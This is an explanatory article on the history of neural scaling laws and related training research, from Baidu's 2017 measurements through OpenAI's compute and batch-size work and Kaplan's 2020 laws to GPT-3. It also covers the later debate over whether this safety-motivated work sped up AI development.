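# Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer: safety-adjacent research that advanced AI capabilities

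## Background: how language models are trained and what counts as spillover

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give a neural network's error as a function of its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known ones for language models came from OpenAI in 2020, and members of its safety team contributed to the work. Hyperparameter transfer, introduced in 2022, is a way to choose a large model's training settings by tuning a smaller one. Both lines of work began as attempts to understand training and became standard tools for doing it. Scaling laws have since become the usual example in a debate within AI safety over whether people who feared advanced AI helped speed up its development. There is now a similar worry about research into how trained networks work internally, because its findings could also be used to improve training.

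### What a language model learns to do

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. After "The cat sat on the", a good model puts much of its probability on "mat" or "floor" and almost none on "of". The training data doesn't need labels because the right answer is the token that came next in the text.

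Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers report the average over many tokens, called the cross-entropy. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary an equal chance would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 2, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is roughly 13.5%. Human writing is too unpredictable for a model to reach a loss of zero, which would require predicting every token with certainty.

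This narrow score matters because other abilities tend to improve along with it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and found that lower loss went with consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. Individual skills follow the loss less closely. Arithmetic ability, for example, can jump abruptly as models get larger, while the average loss falls smoothly.

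### Parameters, learning rate and Adam

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that consists of a stack of layers. A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through them. Each layer multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers. The entries in these tables are the model's parameters, which training adjusts.

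Depth and width determine the number of parameters. A standard layer of width *d* has four *d* × *d* tables for attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and two *d* × 4*d* tables for a calculation on each token separately. That makes 4*d*² + 8*d*² = 12*d*² parameters per layer, so the whole model has about 12 × depth × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to OpenAI's count of 174.6 billion.

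Training repeats one step many times (250,000 in most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues). In each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. The loss can grow out of control if the rate is too high, and a rate that is too low wastes computation.

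The rule that turns gradients into parameter changes is the optimizer. The usual choice for years has been Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, and which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most common optimizers in deep learning. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, the update is

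change = −(learning rate) × *m* / (√*v* + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* cancels the scale of the gradient, so a parameter whose gradients are always a thousand times larger than its neighbour's still moves about as far. If a parameter's gradients keep the same sign, each step is about as large as the learning rate. If they flip sign from batch to batch, *m* shrinks and so does the step.

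Hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size, width and depth, are settings that people choose before training and that the model does not learn from the data. Choosing them for a large model is hard because the best values change as the model grows. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3 and lowered the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest, with a width of 768, to 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. Trial and error at full size is too expensive. When the same team found a bug in the filter that should have kept test questions out of the training text, they could not afford to train GPT-3 again. Hyperparameter transfer aims to avoid the expense of full-size trials by providing a reliable way to choose settings from small runs.

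### What training costs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes, and a short formula estimates it. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2*N* operations for a model with *N* parameters. Working out the gradients costs about twice as much again. The program needs one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the intermediate values inside the network, and each set takes about as many operations as the prediction did. That adds 4*N*. The total is 6*N* per token, and over *D* tokens of training

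*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

For GPT-3, *N* is 174.6 billion and *D* is 300 billion, so *C* is about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,640 days. *D* counts every token processed, including repeats. Training used GPT-3's copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of its filtered web text. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for the models they looked at.

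The estimate is still in general use. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies it to a list of recent open models, including Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3-8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times as much compute to train, because it was trained on 120 times as many tokens. Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their parameters on each token, so for them *N* is the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, another model on the list, has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model generates answers and is updated based on their scores, needs a different multiplier because generating the answers also takes compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 8*N* operations per generated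 token, or 10*N* if a second, fixed model also evaluates the text.

### Why a power law looks straight

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. For loss *L* and model size *N*, it has the form

*L* = *A* × *N*^(−α),

where *A* and α are constants fitted to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.076 for model size. Doubling the number of parameters then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, for a small model and a large one alike. Halving the loss on that curve would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

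Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *L* = log *A* − α log *N*, a straight line with slope −α. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so under a power law each doubling of *N* moves a point the same distance right and the same distance down. A team planning an expensive run can therefore train several small models, check that their results fall on a line, and extend the line to predict *L* for a larger model before building it.

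Extending the curve can give wrong predictions. Loss has a floor above zero, which the formula from Kaplan and colleagues leaves out, though they accepted that the curve must flatten eventually. When the formula includes a floor, only the loss above it follows a straight line, and nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a wrong guess at the floor distorts the estimate of α. He treats scaling laws as empirical regularities that hold as long as the design, data mixture, optimizer and tokenizer stay comparable from run to run.

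### Spillover, and three questions about it

Capability spillover is the gain in AI capabilities that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls much the same thing "capabilities externalities" and proposes a test for safety research, which should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities and ideally leave general capabilities unchanged. Work on anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, can meet this standard. A formula for reaching a lower loss on a given budget fails this test, so the safety case for it needs a different basis.

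Forecasting is the usual safety reason for studying scaling. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists research on scaling and on the emergence of new abilities among its safety priorities, on the grounds that governments and developers need to know what is coming in time to prepare. One respondent worried that the same research would advance dual-use capabilities enough to offset the benefit. "Safety-adjacent" is a fair name for such work. People do it, fund it or defend it for safety reasons, but it directly produces general knowledge about how models behave, which is available to anyone who builds them.

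Arguments about safety-adjacent research often conflate three questions that need different evidence: who did the work and why, who used it, and whether it affected how soon capabilities arrived.

Motive and authorship are the easiest things to find out about a piece of research, and the least informative. People often label work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers "safety-relevant" by default, which *Safetywashing* (2024) calls "safety by association". Readers can learn little from the label about what the work advanced. A sincere motive also doesn't stop other people from using a result for their own ends.

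The list of contributions to GPT-3 credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with applying scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size, which is direct evidence that OpenAI used the findings immediately. It doesn't show whether the findings led to the model being built sooner, because OpenAI or another company might have built much the same model a few months later by cruder methods.

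Judging how a piece of research affected timing requires asking what would have happened, and when, if nobody had done or published it. The forum post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* makes the point that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if somebody else would soon have made it. A discovery made far ahead of its time may also have little impact. One reply cites Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were neglected until several other scientists rediscovered them decades later, so he got the priority but seems not to have changed much. For research inside a company, doing the work and publishing it have separate counterfactuals. If OpenAI had kept its scaling laws private, it could still have used them to train GPT-3, but its competitors would have had to measure their own.

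### Mechanistic interpretability and the induction head

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, presented it as a way to address safety problems in current models and anticipate them in later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists similar uses, such as detecting hidden behaviours and removing dangerous capabilities.

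The standard example of a finding is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones according to its own pattern. If a passage contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the induction head raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as preceded by "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it forward. A model needs at least two layers for this, because a single head on its own compares two tokens without any information about their neighbours.

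Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by running models on random strings of tokens, each repeated, so that memorised phrases were no help. They then followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, in a short window visible as a bump in the loss curve. The models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text in the same window. Disabling the heads in small attention-only models destroyed much of that ability, which is strong causal evidence, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later work partly closed this gap. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that two models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, got worse at pattern-matching tasks when their induction heads were switched off.

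The finding also bears on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had left one-layer transformers out of their power-law fits because those models did not follow the trend. Olsson and colleagues thought it quite plausible that this was because one-layer models lack induction heads. They compared scaling laws to thermodynamics and interpretability to the study of single particles, and saw the induction head as a first link between the two. If they are right, research into a network's internals can explain features of the loss curve, which training teams work to lower.

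Interpretability researchers know that their work could advance capabilities as well as safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the question of how to reduce the risks of the research itself. Still, an induction head is a less obvious concern than a scaling law. A training team can use a scaling law to choose model size and token count, because it predicts how much each choice will reduce the loss. The explanation of an induction head describes how two attention heads work together, but it doesn't identify a setting to change. Some later findings about how structures form during training may come closer to doing so. Can anyone use the scaling case to predict which interpretability findings will end up in training recipes?

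## 2016 to 2020: OpenAI's safety team measures how loss falls with scale

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and started a safety team. At Google he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tried to ground the subject in the machine learning of the day. At OpenAI he worked with Jared Kaplan, a physics professor at Johns Hopkins, and Sam McCandlish, who came on a fellowship. They studied how much a network gains from more data, parameters and compute. By January 2020 they had formulas that answered this for language models, though others had already published parts of the answer.

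### Power laws at Baidu

The first broad measurements came from the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran the same experiment on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took a strong existing model, shuffled its training set and made subsets, each about twice as large as the last. On each subset they trained the model in many sizes, kept the version that did best on held-out data, and plotted its error against the amount of training data. The runs took about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips most researchers use to train networks.

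On logarithmic axes the points fell on straight lines in all four domains, though the slopes differed widely. In image classification, the share of wrong first guesses was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.309, so doubling the number of images removed about a fifth of the mistakes. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was only −0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by about 4.4%, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Learning theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and the Baidu team could not explain why the measured ones were different.

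Changing the model shifted the line up or down but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues got almost exactly the same slope from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse without changing the slope. Switching the optimizer to Adam lowered the loss of their character-predicting models by about 5%, again with nearly the same slope. These results suggest that a better design gives a one-time improvement but doesn't much change the rate at which more data helps.

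The Baidu researchers had a commercial motive, which was to learn how data, computation and model design combine to improve products. They offered scaling as a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which they thought depended too much on luck. They suggested that a team could use the curves to compare designs on small datasets and scale up only the best one, to project the compute needed for a target accuracy, or to treat a run that fell off the curve as a sign of badly chosen hyperparameters. Nobody at Baidu claimed a safety purpose for any of these uses. Training teams use scaling laws in all these ways today.

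Hestness and colleagues cite earlier hints of the pattern in a 2001 language study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, and in Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser whose error followed a power law as its training data grew. Amodei, the lead author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, later moved from Baidu to Google and then OpenAI, so he may have brought the idea with him.

### Counting compute

OpenAI's first contribution was *AI and compute*, a May 2018 analysis in which Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known systems since 2012. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

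The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. When a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they used the number of GPUs and the days of training, and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that starts the chart, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend that covers five orders of magnitude.

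This post did state a safety purpose. Amodei and Hernandez argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it urgent to address safety and malicious use, and that "we must get out ahead of these trends rather than belatedly reacting to them". But the chart tracks only compute. They wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", and gave no curve showing how much better.

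They also wrote that larger runs had been of limited value between 2014 and 2016 because of diminishing returns on data parallelism, the practice of splitting each batch of training examples across many chips. With this method, extra chips help only if the batch can grow to use them.

### The noise in the gradient

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how large the batch can usefully get. A training program never computes the true gradient, the average over all possible examples. It computes an average over one batch of *B* examples, which equals the true gradient plus random error, and the variance of that error shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve, chose the best step size for a gradient this noisy, and got

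improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + *B*_noise / *B*).

The maximum is the progress a step would make with a noise-free gradient, and *B*_noise is the gradient noise scale. When the batch is far smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress of each step, so a team can use twice as many chips and finish in about half the time for the same total compute. When the batch equals the noise scale, each step makes half the maximum progress. When the batch is far larger, extra examples barely increase the progress per step.

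The exact noise scale depends on the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation to measure, so they mostly used a simpler version. This is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A program that already splits its batches across machines can measure it with almost no extra computation by comparing the gradient's length before and after averaging over the machines.

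To test the theory, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and found the size at which returns began to fall off, which they called the critical batch size. A run at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2. The simple noise scale predicted it only to within roughly a factor of ten, but that is useful to a team that would otherwise have to find it by trial and error.

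The scaling laws later used two of their measurements. The noise scale rises as the loss falls, often by a factor of ten or more over a training run. At a given loss, it hardly depends on model size, at least for the LSTMs they tested. A model that reaches a lower loss can therefore use a larger batch, so a team can use more compute to train it without waiting much longer.

McCandlish and colleagues said they broadly wanted to understand how learning scales with compute and data, and cited the Baidu work as having addressed that question. Joel Hestness, one of the Baidu researchers, commented on a draft. They also thanked Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher known for AI alignment work, for the initial ideas. Little else in the work relates to safety. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *How AI training scales* (2018), reported that ever larger batches would become useful and described this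 as "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

### The reasons the team gave

The fullest statement of motive came years later, after several of these researchers had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released, one speaker describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on top of language models as "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models "weren't smart enough" for it. In RLHF, a method that Amodei, Christiano, Tom Brown and others had published in 2017, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

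Another speaker adds that the scaling work was done in Amodei's safety team "because we thought that forecasting AI trends was important" for getting people to take the team and the problem of safety seriously, and someone agrees. The transcript doesn't identify the speakers, but a forum commenter who quoted the passage attributed the remark about RLHF to Amodei and the one about forecasting to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder.

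These recollections come from people with a stake in how the story is told, so documents from the time should count for more. The forecasting motive has good support, because *AI and compute* gave the same reason in 2018, before anyone had cause to defend it. The RLHF motive fits the order of events, but the papers on scaling do not mention it. Kaplan and colleagues presented their 2020 paper as a study of what language-model performance depends on, and ended it with suggestions for training larger models.

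Amodei also gave a simpler reason in *Improving AI*, a 2023 interview with the investor Anjney Midha. He traced his confidence to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could translate into French, though badly, after seeing five examples. While other people saw a poor translator, he and his colleagues saw "the beginning of something amazing" and believed that the pattern would hold as they scaled the model up. This motive is compatible with the others and would have been enough alone to make them build GPT-3.

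A team that wants a model good enough for RLHF has a reason to train a bigger one, and perhaps to measure how big it needs to be, but it doesn't need to publish the measurements. The strongest safety reason for the work, forecasting in order to be taken seriously, does require publication, because the forecast has to reach people outside the team, who included other companies that trained language models. Whether publishing the measurements sped up AI is disputed.

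The forecasts later served their stated purpose. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told a US Senate forum that compute for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, that scaling laws had shown that more compute makes AI smarter "in a predictable way", and that serious preparation for transformative AI was therefore justified.

### What Kaplan and colleagues trained

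Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The text came from web pages linked on Reddit with at least three net upvotes, a crude filter for pages worth reading. They held back 660 million tokens for testing and also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web text.

Their *N* leaves out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. When they included it, models of different depths seemed to follow different trends, and without it the points fell on one line. For a network of a given size, the balance between depth and width barely affected loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A training team could therefore choose depth and width to suit its hardware and concentrate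 on total size.

Three power laws summarise the results. Each applies when its quantity is the only limit on performance, so the law for model size assumes ample data and training to convergence, and the law for compute assumes the best choice of model size.

| What limits the model | Formula for the loss | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000 times |
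| Training tokens, *D* | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% lower | about 1,000,000 times |

The compute law is the most useful one for planning a budget. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891. A model with a loss of 2.30 assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 10%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.05 and raises that probability to nearly 13%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, times as much compute, which is a little over a million times.

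The returns look poor, and Kaplan and colleagues said that they diminish. But at the tenfold annual growth that Amodei and Hernandez had measured, compute would increase a millionfold in six years. The team could combine that growth rate with the relationship between compute and loss to forecast the loss that models would reach by a given date, provided that both trends held.

The lines fitted the loss almost as well on text from sources the models had never trained on, with a roughly constant increase in loss. LSTMs matched transformers on the first few tokens of a passage and fell behind on later ones. Unlike in the Baidu comparisons, the choice of network made a large difference here, because transformers make much better use of long stretches of earlier text.

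### Size and data together

Real runs are usually short of both parameters and data, and Kaplan and colleagues combined the two laws into one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [ (*N*_c / *N*)^(α_N/α_D) + *D*_c / *D* ]^α_D.

The formula reduces to the law for model size when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited, because the first term vanishes. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, *N*_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and *D*_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from those of the separate fits.

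For a model with a billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text, the first term is about 3,500 and the second about 800. The predicted loss is 2.37, only 2% higher than with unlimited data. With a tenth of the text, the second term grows to about 8,200 and the loss to 2.62, so data becomes the bigger bottleneck.

A model trained on too little data overfits, meaning it keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. To keep overfitting from distorting their measurements, the researchers used early stopping, ending each run once the loss on held-out text stopped falling. From their fits, they concluded that the data needed to avoid a penalty grows as *N*^0.74, where *N* is model size, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data.

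Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that the best model size for word prediction grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.7, so data has to grow faster than the model. By their estimate, doubling the model's size calls for about 2.7 times as much text, while Kaplan and colleagues estimated about 1.7 times. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement in their discussion of related work but did not resolve it.

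*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, appeared four months before Kaplan and colleagues' paper and also modelled error as a function of model size and data size together, for images as well as text. Kaplan and colleagues described its formula as similar to theirs. Theirs rested on three assumptions about how the loss should behave at the extremes. They admitted that the third, which fixes how quickly the penalty for limited data should fade, had much weaker theoretical support than the others, and said that the quality of the fit was its best justification. The fit was poor for the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps.

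### How to spend a compute budget

Most of the practical advice comes from a formula that replaces data with training time:

*L*(*N*, *S*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.077 + (*S*_c / *S*)^0.76.

*S* is the number of training steps, adjusted to what a very large batch would need, and *S*_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss a model of this size would reach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping earlier.

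With a fixed compute budget, a larger model lowers the first term but raises the second, because each step takes more compute and the model gets fewer steps. At the best size, these two effects of a slight increase in size cancel out. Because the exponents are 0.077 and 0.76, the second term is then about a tenth of the first. So the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a model that could reach a lower loss and stop when its loss is still about 10% above its minimum.

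Researchers at the time usually trained a smaller model until it had almost stopped improving, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean a loss about 2% above its limit. By their calculation, the compute-efficient run uses a model 2.7 times larger, makes 7.7 times fewer updates and reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. Any model from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs no more than about 20% extra compute.

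The compute-optimal allocation put most additional compute into model size. The best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the number of tokens as *C*^0.27, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on about 1.9 times as many tokens. The number of steps grew only as *C*^0.03, so nearly all the additional text went into larger batches. The critical batch size, which the 2018 noise scale predicts, roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%, so a larger, better model can use the additional chips. "Big models may be more important than big data," the researchers wrote. Measurements in 2022 overturned this split in favour of much more data.

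They listed other reasons for caution. They had no theory to explain any of the laws, so they could not know where the laws would stop holding. They had tuned learning rates but might have missed another hyperparameter, such as the scale of the initial weights, that affects how models scale. For most runs they set the learning rate with a rule of thumb that was linear in the logarithm of model size, and they warned that it failed above ten billion parameters. The rule gives a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion. They also warned that smooth progress in loss could hide abrupt changes in skill, as later happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.

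The laws also contradicted one another when extended far enough. If data grows only as *C*^0.27, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues said these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and expected their formulas to fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have learned all the reliable information in text.

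### From the fitted lines to GPT-3

GPT-3 was the first large training run to rely on these results. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as any model in the scaling study. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes how some of the company's future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total compute budget might be the most important ingredient. In 2019 they made the idea precise with scaling laws, and the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results".

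"In part" seems right. Amodei's account of GPT-2 suggests that he would have wanted a much larger model anyway, and he could use the laws to argue for paying for one. The size law predicts a loss of about 2.3 after full training for a model of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.6 for a model with 175 billion. To support a proposal to spend a hundred times more, the team could point to a trend that had held over six orders of magnitude in model size, instead of relying on a hunch.

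Brown and colleagues also chose GPT-3's depth and width to suit the layout of their chips, citing the finding that a model's shape hardly affects its loss. They measured the gradient noise scale during training to guide their choice of batch size. They trained smaller versions of GPT-3 partly to check the power law over a wider range, and reported at most a slight departure from it.

OpenAI didn't follow the allocation formula exactly when it trained GPT-3. For GPT-3's training compute, about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the 2020 fit gives a model of roughly 300 billion parameters trained on a little over 150 billion tokens. That is nearly twice the size OpenAI chose and about half the text. By the same fit, OpenAI used only a fifth to a quarter more compute than it needed, and a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. GPT-3 was therefore smaller for its amount of training text than the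 scaling laws implied it should be, though still large by the standards of 2022.

The scaling study had named whether lower loss would turn into useful skills as an open question, so Brown and colleagues had no guarantee that it would. Their tests of GPT-3 provided enough evidence that it did to persuade many other developers to scale up too. Training the model had used about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down.

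## 2020 to 2026: the dispute over whether the scaling work sped up AI

In 2021 Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, a competitor that promised to put safety first. Some people in the AI safety community think this group had already done more harm than its safety work could undo, by showing the industry that bigger language models work. Others think the industry would soon have found out anyway, or that it was better to find out early. Much of the disagreement is about whether the formulas of January 2020, GPT-3 a few months later, or ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded other companies to spend heavily on language models.

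### How other laboratories reacted

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had come out "to remarkably little interest from researchers". He believed scale was the main ingredient of intelligence, but thought the idea was so unpopular that few organisations would change their plans, let alone start an arms race. More people took notice of GPT-3 in June 2020, when OpenAI let outside developers try it.

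The journalist Karen Hao describes in her book about OpenAI how other companies approached scaling. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models. DeepMind gave the work more resources after GPT-3. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, asked for similar resources, didn't get them and scraped together their own. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models without dropping any of their existing research. Hao concludes that nobody outside OpenAI committed money to scaling without reservation until after ChatGPT.

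Her conclusion is about money, and other companies did train large models before then. According to its paper on Gopher, DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter model in November and December 2020, half a year after the GPT-3 paper. Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion that October, and Google announced one with 540 billion in April 2022. All four were larger than GPT-3.

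### The charge against the scaling team

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies from within the safety community, wrote one of the fullest versions of the charge in a 2025 essay. He calls the researchers "moderate accelerationists" because, in his view, their actions sped AI up a great deal and their safety reasons for them were flawed. Most of his evidence about the OpenAI years comes from Hao's book.

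According to Hao, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single model. At the time, people considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually, but Amodei insisted. He reasoned that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and then hold the model back, which would give it a lead over less careful competitors. The plan depended on OpenAI waiting, but the company opened GPT-3 to developers within weeks of the paper. Ellen says this was not what Amodei had intended.

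Ellen adds that without the team's earlier work on GPT-2, there might have been no money for GPT-3. By his account, Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI until April 2019, when a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then invested a billion dollars, most of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's computers. The team also published its methods, which Ellen finds hard to reconcile with a wish to hold competitors back. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought something like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles.

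Ellen says the essay is not a balanced analysis. He wrote it to argue the opposing case, and he admits that it makes GPT look like the work of the safety group alone, even though Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling and Alec Radford led the team jointly with Amodei. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic, but did not have time to go through the claims. Even if the employee is right about Anthropic, the timing question depends more on Hao's reporting about Google, DeepMind and Meta.

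### Would somebody else have done it?

The usual reply is that another company would soon have scaled language models anyway. An exchange from August 2020 is a better guide to that claim than most later arguments, because the participants did not yet know what other companies would do. They were discussing a forum question about whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

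One participant argued that models were growing without OpenAI. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters "as practically an afterthought", and Microsoft had apparently trained one with 17 billion mainly to test its training software. The participant said these companies didn't need a theory of intelligence to see that bigger models beat smaller ones. In this view, OpenAI differed only in being willing to make one large jump while the others scaled up gradually, and the difference in timing was "at best a handful of years".

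A reply pointed out that a handful of years is a lot if powerful AI may be only a decade or so away. It is also decisive for who gets there first. The obvious next step can go untaken for a long time: the compute needed for AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, had to fall to about $1,000 before any researcher cared enough to try it, though countless companies could have afforded it years earlier. And 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had announced an ordinary model even as large as Microsoft's, let alone GPT-3. (Google had a larger mixture-of-experts model, but its parameter count isn't comparable.)

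The defender's "at best a handful of years" and Ellen's "at least a few years" are nearly the same estimate. The defender and Ellen disagree about whether a delay of that length would have been worthwhile. The defender said they would rather OpenAI reach advanced AI in 2024 than somebody else reach it in 2026.

A rough calculation gives a somewhat shorter delay for GPT-3, about a year. Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020, and GPT-3 was ten times larger. By the allocation formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model ten times larger calls for about 23 times the compute. OpenAI had measured tenfold annual growth in compute, and at that rate the increase takes 1.4 years, so another company would have matched GPT-3 in the middle of 2021. But OpenAI and DeepMind accounted for much of that growth. A company that built large models only to test software or win a benchmark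 might well have stopped before reaching that size, so a year is probably a low estimate.

Any large technology company could have paid to train GPT-3, which Gwern estimated cost about $5 million, but these companies lacked enough confidence that the result would be worth it. The three OpenAI releases differed in how much they raised that confidence.

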